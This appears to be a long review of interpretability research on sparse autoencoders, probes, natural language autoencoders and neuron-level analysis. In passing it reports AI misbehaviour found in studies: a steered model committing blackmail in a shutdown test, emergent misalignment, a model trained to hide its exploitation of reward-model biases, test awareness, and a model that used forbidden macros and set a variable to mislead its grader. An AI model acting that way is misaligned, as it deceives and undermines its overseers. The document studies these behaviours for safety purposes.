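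Later work has narrowed the gap. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents by looking at the text that activates a latent instead of its effect on the output.

They give each latent two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction seems to promote most, judging by the model's own output weights. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. To get the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the latent up strongly. If p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

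output score = (1 − r/V) × p after steering − (1 − r/V) × p before steering

A latent in layer 8 of the smaller Gemma 2 model is active on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on a sentence about a woman. At high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced text about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess".

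Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. Those with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the model, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both. So in this sample, the latents that were easiest to name from their activating text were usually poor choices for steering.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering task on the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

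| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of the improvement appeared before they applied the filter. They suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions, or because the language model that judges the answers is unstable. The filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. It discards latents along with their concepts, so it doesn't help someone whose concept has only a poor latent. Prompting still scored about twice as high.

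*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests another improvement. It reports that choosing the latents whose activations best correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Latents that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, even when their correlations weren't the highest. Feature splitting may be one reason, since choosing only the highest-scoring latents can leave useful ones out.

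### Two latents for "green"

Output scores depend on the words a latent promotes directly, but a latent can also affect the model's answer through other latents in later layers. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (*Circuits Updates*, May 2026) used these connections between latents to explain why two latents that look the same can have different effects.

In one experiment, a Claude model was asked for the colour of grass. Two latents in its middle layers, A and B, were active on the same token. Both promoted words for "green", and their top examples were similar, mostly about green in computer code. Suppressing B changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing A changed nothing.

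The two latents connect to different later latents. Latent A connects to latents for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages, while latent B connects to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". If that account is right, latent A should affect answers about hex codes. When Goel and colleagues asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing latent A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

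Whether a latent affects the answer depends on the prompt. Latent A was active on the grass question without driving the answer, but it did drive the answer to another question. One failed steering experiment therefore doesn't show that a latent only detects things and never affects the output.

To see whether connections help in general, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

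| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top activating text | 0.457 |
| Activating text and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions did barely better than chance, a serious problem for anyone who chooses latents by name. Using downstream connections helped, but the best score was still much closer to that of a random ranking than to a perfect one. The exact numbers don't mean much because there were only 10 groups, and the researchers ask readers to treat the result like an informal update at a lab meeting.

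They also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes this as a test and refuses to take part. Several latents seemed to be about desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it. The others connected to latents about discussing it. Turning up the first latent made the model commit blackmail, and turning up any of the others did not. A monitor built on one of the others could raise an alarm whenever a user discussed desperation, even if that latent had no influence on what the model did.

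### The strongest case: emotion concepts

Steering is most convincing when a direction's natural activity predicts the effect of steering with it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tested for this relationship in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. To get a direction for an emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed from each emotion's direction the components along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

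The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and wants help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, made the "terrified" direction more active in the later layers.

The main experiment used 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. It had three steps:

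1. The model chose between every pair of activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. The researchers turned these into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess.
2. They measured how active each emotion direction naturally was when the model read about each activity. The activity of "blissful" had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and that of "hostile" had a correlation of −0.74.
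3. They steered with 35 of the directions, one at a time, on the words for half of the activities and left the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303.

On the usual Elo scale, if the model chose an option half the time, a gain of 212 points would raise that to about 77%, and a loss of 303 would instead lower it to about 15%.

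Across the 35 directions, the natural correlation measured in the second step predicted the size and sign of the steering effect well (correlation 0.85). This is much better evidence than a single successful clamp. A direction that is never active in normal use would have no natural correlation to compare with its steering effect. Side effects of pushing too hard would have no obvious reason to match the natural correlations so closely, including which directions raise the scores and which lower them.

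The directions aren't independent, because many of them differ mainly in how positive or negative the emotion is. If steering works mostly through that shared difference, the 35 results are closer to repeated measurements of one effect than to 35 separate confirmations. The pushes were also large, at half the average length of an activation. Adding a direction shows that the direction can shift the model's preferences, but not how much the model's ordinary preferences depend on it.

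Sofroniew and colleagues also found that these directions affect how often the model blackmails people, flatters users or cheats on the scoring of a task. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

The researchers found these directions by choosing emotions in advance and averaging the model's activations on labelled stories, rather than taking them from an SAE. This method is close to the difference in means, which beat SAEs on AxBench. The study is therefore good evidence that a known direction can influence a model's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether an SAE would have found these directions without labels.

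## What have features been good for in practice?

SAE latents did worse than prompts and simpler directions at steering, but steering is only one possible use. If latents match properties that a model works with, they should make it easier to detect dangerous requests or find out why a model misbehaves. Researchers can test this by comparing latents with simpler tools on a task with a known answer.

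### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to use activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 to detect harmful requests from users.

Their training set combined harmful prompts from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. They added jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful prompts. They turned others into innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new kinds of innocent request.

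They expected latents to do best on these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every entry of the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the training collections. A probe limited to a few latents should have to rely on the main concepts, which ought to carry over to new prompts.

The linear probe instead generalized better than the probes on SAE latents. Its AUROC was 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

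Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction error. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct therefore seems to contain information about harmful intent.

They suggest that the rest may arise because the SAE missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or "harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model, since it depends partly on the values of whoever labels the prompts. In that case, even a perfect dictionary might lack a latent for it, and a safety monitor would still need a probe.

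### The same comparison on 113 datasets

A method's performance on one task can be a poor guide to its performance on others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

With so many SAEs and datasets, some SAE probes will beat other methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, then measured only that method on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes made average test performance slightly worse. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were few, when one answer was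 much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

Latents did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when the text changed between training and testing. One latent, named for "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because the latent isn't active on the French phrase. Its name would have misled anyone who used it on other languages.

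Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues' main tests used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried using the highest activation on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probe learn how to combine information across tokens. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

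This is unsurprising because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information about the text that the activation lacks. They can help a classifier only by making information in the activation easier to learn, and a linear probe on the original activation often learns it easily enough.

### Finding a cause that nobody suspected

Both studies did find latents useful for inspecting datasets. When Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, they found one that responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the results understate the SAE's contribution.

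Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human-written and AI-written text. The AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space, so a latent that responds mostly to punctuation could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.82. But they could also have found the flaw with logistic regression. When they ran the trained logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

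OpenAI has a more impressive case. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice in many subjects. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

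To look for the cause, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 test prompts, and kept the 1,000 or so latents whose average activity had increased most.
3. They turned up each of these latents in the original GPT-4o, and kept the 10 that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
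4. They examined the text that activates those 10 latents and gave them names.

Wang and colleagues named the latent with the strongest control over misalignment "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had selected latents for that effect, so the suppression is a more independent test. When they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for insecure code, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" persona, which hints at the role of personas without relying on the SAE.

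The toxic persona latent was active in every emergently misaligned model examined, and its activity sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before ordinary tests detected any. However, repairing the model didn't require the latent, since fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

### Do latents help more with unknown concepts?

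In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that these mixed results fit a pattern. SAEs lose to other methods when someone specifies a concept in advance and the task is to detect, strengthen or remove it. They succeed when the task is to find concepts that nobody has specified. For example, a researcher might search a dictionary for latents that predict whether people click on a headline.

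A later comparison described by Lamsiyah and colleagues fits the first half of this claim. For making Llama 3.1 answer in a chosen language, a difference in means computed on ordinary activations scored 84.5, while one computed on SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Peng and colleagues also accept that SAEs are getting better at handling known concepts.

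In all the discoveries described so far, researchers already knew which two things to compare, such as harmful and harmless prompts or a model before and after fine-tuning, and the SAE helped them describe the difference. Simpler tools can also do some of this, as the punctuation example shows. But a dictionary can split a difference into several parts, each with its own examples, while a single classifier mixes them together.

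A dictionary also can't reveal a concept for which it has no latent. A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden, misaligned objective and challenged teams of researchers to find it. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending a visit to the doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

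In later work, Bricken and colleagues gave the same challenge to AI agents. The agents could succeed when the SAE's training data included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed when it didn't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) repeated the challenge with an SAE trained only on general data. The agents found latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them, and the SAE didn't reliably help them succeed. SAEs may be better at finding unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, but here the most important concept was missing from the dictionary.

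### Skipping the dictionary

Several newer tools turn an activation directly into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, they trained a model to give clues to a secret word without saying it, and the oracle revealed the word.

An oracle can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and then answer as anyone who had read that text would. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rewordings of the question also raised or lowered oracles' scores by up to 10%.

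The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates a model's activations into words that the model associates with them. It uses Jacobians, which are matrices that record how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Averaging these matrices over many token positions gives one linear map per layer, which does the translation. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. This version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Because the lens produces individual tokens, it is less suited to ideas that take a sentence to express.

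### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text instead of a list of active latents. It has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The activation verbalizer, V, takes in an activation x as if it were the embedding of a token in a prompt, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
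- The activation reconstructor, R, reads only that explanation and tries to reproduce x.

Training makes the average squared error small:

loss = ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since its target is known. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

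This loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both modules on these guesses before reinforcement learning, and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the guesses, the NLAs explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in activations, and the finished ones explained 60% to 80%.

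### Reading Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used an NLA while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

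That discovery is good evidence for the method because the researchers could check the hypothesis without relying on the NLA. It would also have been hard to make with a probe, since nobody had a reason to train one to detect whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do in real use. A model may write down its suspicion or only represent it internally. For each transcript, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the explanations referred to a test.

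Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the model was aware of being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned any suspicion, and under 1% on ordinary conversations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Adding a steering vector for "this is a test" raised it, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

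These results support the direction of the effect more than the exact percentages. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of referring to a test, the chance of at least one reference would be 26% among 50 explanations (1 − 0.994⁵⁰) and 70% among 200, with no change in the model. The measure can also miss awareness that the model expresses in its written reasoning. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, that reasoning showed awareness more often than the NLA detected it.

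### Finding the hidden objective

The model with the invented Oxford study is a clearer test because the researchers know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools to investigate the model. To win, Claude had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models.

Agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found explanations that described the addition as a known reward-model bias.

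The NLA helped, but agents still failed at least 85% of the time. When the agents could search the model's initial training data, which contained the documents about the Oxford study, plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The scoring may also have favoured the NLA somewhat, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the earlier rules undervalued evidence from inside the model and added a rule to give credit for it.

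It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held information about the Oxford study. When it mentions the study, it might be drawing on that knowledge instead of the activation. This hardly matters for finding the objective, but it matters if someone takes the explanation as a record of what the model was computing at that moment.

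### How often are the explanations wrong?

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. In one test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 correctly identified the topic as the history of Korea's Joseon dynasty, but referred to a historical source that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that this NLA's claims were 64% accurate for themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to look for themes, and to trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens.

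An explanation can produce a good reconstruction and still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by training two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's best guesses, as usual, and the other started from explanations in which the researchers had told Claude to make every statement false.

| | Started from best guesses | Started from false statements |
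|---|---|---|
| Variance explained at the end | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less accurate. One explanation is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude made things up, it usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on descriptions of that token explained 67% of the variance. These were small NLAs trained on little data, and their claims were much less accurate than the Opus 4.6 NLA's.

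Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in explanations from another NLA for a Qwen2.5 model. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher. But the reconstruction stayed accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations and got much worse when he masked their main content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist of an explanation and hardly at all on its details.

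In Dingeto's experiments with artificial stories, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false words carried information that only that reconstructor could use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in the Claude NLAs. For instance, translating explanations into French barely affected the reconstruction.

Researchers have begun to reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This substantially improved accuracy, but doing it throughout training made the explanations vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead reward an explanation for describing the whole range of activations that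 would fit it. Suppose one explanation fits activations of either −1 or 1, and another fits a smooth spread around 0 with the same variance. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average error, so ordinary training scores the explanations equally. The new method distinguishes between them, and it slowed the growth of false claims.

Bazzani and Mossing's reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text. It neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's own state, which are the ones an auditor most wants to trust. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection to the reconstruction test. In one case, a Claude model used macros after a user had forbidden them, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. An accurate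 reconstruction would show that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the activation played the role the explanation describes.

Interventions can test such a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward and then asked it for an odd number, and it usually gave an even one. They took the NLA's explanation of the reward instruction, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations made it choose odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to recur in the public version of the model.

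*Would this change your answer?* (2026) is a broader test of whether a method can predict which edits to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other methods that read activations predicted such effects no better than someone who had only the transcript.

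### What happens to the coverage problem?

An NLA has no fixed list of concepts, so unlike a dictionary, it can describe a rare idea, or a combination of ideas, that would never get its own latent. This probably explains why the NLA could name reward-model bias when the SAE couldn't. Bazzani and Mossing found further evidence that an NLA's explanations contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a writer's native language, or when a book was written, from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model may not need the NLA for such questions.

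Verbalizer explanations still have gaps, but these are harder to list than a dictionary's. A researcher can search a dictionary for a London borough and find that no latent represents it. If a 500-token explanation doesn't mention deception, the activation may contain no sign of it, or the verbalizer may have left it out because other details improved the reconstruction more. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of how a model solved maths problems became less useful late in training, even as the reconstruction improved. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it.

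An NLA can also miss something because it was run on the wrong layer or token. On the model with the hidden objective, explanations from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the layers mentioned individual biases but never reward models, while explanations from one trained just before the midpoint mentioned both. Running an NLA on every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of explanation, roughly the scale that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider impractical. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over longer stretches of text to save computing power. This made it easier to detect that a model had invented a fact, which showed up across the whole invented passage, but harder to detect a secret word that was clearest at a single token.

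## Would reading neurons directly close the gap?

Natural language autoencoders avoid the learned dictionary by turning activations into prose. In late 2026, several researchers argued for a much older way to avoid it, which is to go back to the model's own neurons. On this view, part of the gap in understanding comes from the dictionaries rather than the model.

Neurons have some clear advantages as units. Each one adds a fixed vector wᵢ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation aᵢ, so apart from any constant offset

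MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

This sum is exact, so there is no reconstruction error. Two researchers who study the same model get the same neurons, and they know how many there are. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million, compared with roughly 47 million latents in its standard Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

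A complete list of neurons is useful only if people can interpret them, and in 2023 it seemed that they couldn't. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score the interpretability of neurons in their one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, it found roughly 5,200 of them (about 1.7%) interpretable by its most generous measure.

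### The case against superposition

Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project, now thinks the field misread its evidence. The October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes polysemantic neurons to ordinary, mostly fixable problems instead of superposition. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the question because it sells an interpretability product called Silico, which it advertises alongside research posts such as *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that Goodfire and OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

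The essay begins with the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in Inception v1 that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits this pattern.

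The last layer of Inception v1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames design problems that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the neurons look less interpretable than they were. After he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If lack of space caused superposition, the small networks should instead have packed unrelated things into the same neurons.

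Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one pattern and then comes to detect related ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these patterns were unrelated.

The two explanations make different predictions. Under superposition, almost any two things that rarely occur together can share a neuron, so you can infer little about a neuron's other functions from one of them. Under recursive generalization, each new function should be close to an earlier one, and researchers should be able to watch it appear during training. Cammarata retrained the original Inception v1 design, tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find, and reports that they took on sensible new functions close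 to their earlier ones.

This is interesting evidence, but it's easy to find a connection between two things after the fact. The V-shape explanation would be more convincing if it predicted how strongly the neuron responds to V-shaped objects it hadn't been tested on. Even if the explanation is right, someone who sees the neuron activate still can't tell whether the image contains a cat or a car.

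The essay also leaves open a kind of superposition that can occur even if each neuron has a single job. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda writes that superposition among neurons makes them polysemantic, but that polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. Finding that neurons have single jobs would therefore count against superposition among neurons. It would be much weaker evidence against superposition in the residual stream, where over a million neurons may write to a few thousand dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular.

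### Ninety percent of what?

Cammarata's most quoted figure is his estimate, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. The neurons in most current language models compare the incoming activation x with two learned patterns, which give a "gate" value g and an "up" value u:

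a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and takes large negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore mostly decides whether the neuron is active, and u decides the sign:

| Gate g | Up u | Activation a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Adds 5.7 times w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Subtracts 5.7 times w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | Almost none |
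| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | Almost none |

A neuron's positive and negative poles push the stream in opposite directions and can respond to different text, so it makes sense to interpret them separately, but doing so affects the headline figure. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. The auditor has to judge whether the weaker responses are part of the same job or count as additional jobs.

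Researchers can set the cutoff as a fraction of a neuron's maximum activation or as a percentage of the tokens on which it is active. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and it is active on 10,000 tokens but exceeds 5 on only 50. A cutoff at half the maximum leaves 50 tokens to examine, while a cutoff at the top 3% leaves 300. Most of those 300 activate the neuron much more weakly, so an auditor is more likely to find a second function. Cammarata says that when he looked closely at strong activations, about 97% of the cases weren't arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small.

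Errors can also make neurons look less interpretable than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". Cammarata's tool did not detect this because it used only the preceding text.

The 1.7% and 90% figures therefore measure different things. The 2023 figure counts neurons in GPT-2 XL whose activity was predicted well by a written explanation. That count depended heavily on the cutoff, since about five times as many neurons passed the generous measure as scored 0.8 or more. The 2026 figure counts poles in a much newer model that seem to have one main function. Running the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL would help to separate the effects of better models, better tools and an easier question.

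### How well can researchers predict a neuron?

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

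A 2.9% rise in loss can mean a substantial drop in ability. In the earlier worked example, a model had a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 was irreducible. A 2.9% rise would take the loss to 2.058 and increase the reducible part by 19%. With the same scaling exponent of 0.15, that would lower the model's effective compute to about 31% of its original value.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron in context and which later neurons used its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". A neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

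This approach can distinguish uses that a list of activating text mixes together. The claim is also weaker than "one neuron, one meaning", because a neuron with several modes still counts as understandable if the modes are few and a short description covers them.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
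- **Simulation:** a model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates into the model in place of the neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be undone after removing it.
- **Writing new text:** a model used the description to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

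The detection score has the same weakness as the "names of drugs" example, where a wrong name scored almost perfectly because random text rarely mentions drugs. Near misses would be a harder test than random text. The simulation result is more informative because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.006. But this result comes from simulating one neuron while the rest of the model works normally. Simulating them all would be much harder because the errors could compound.

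#### Larger models need more neurons

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

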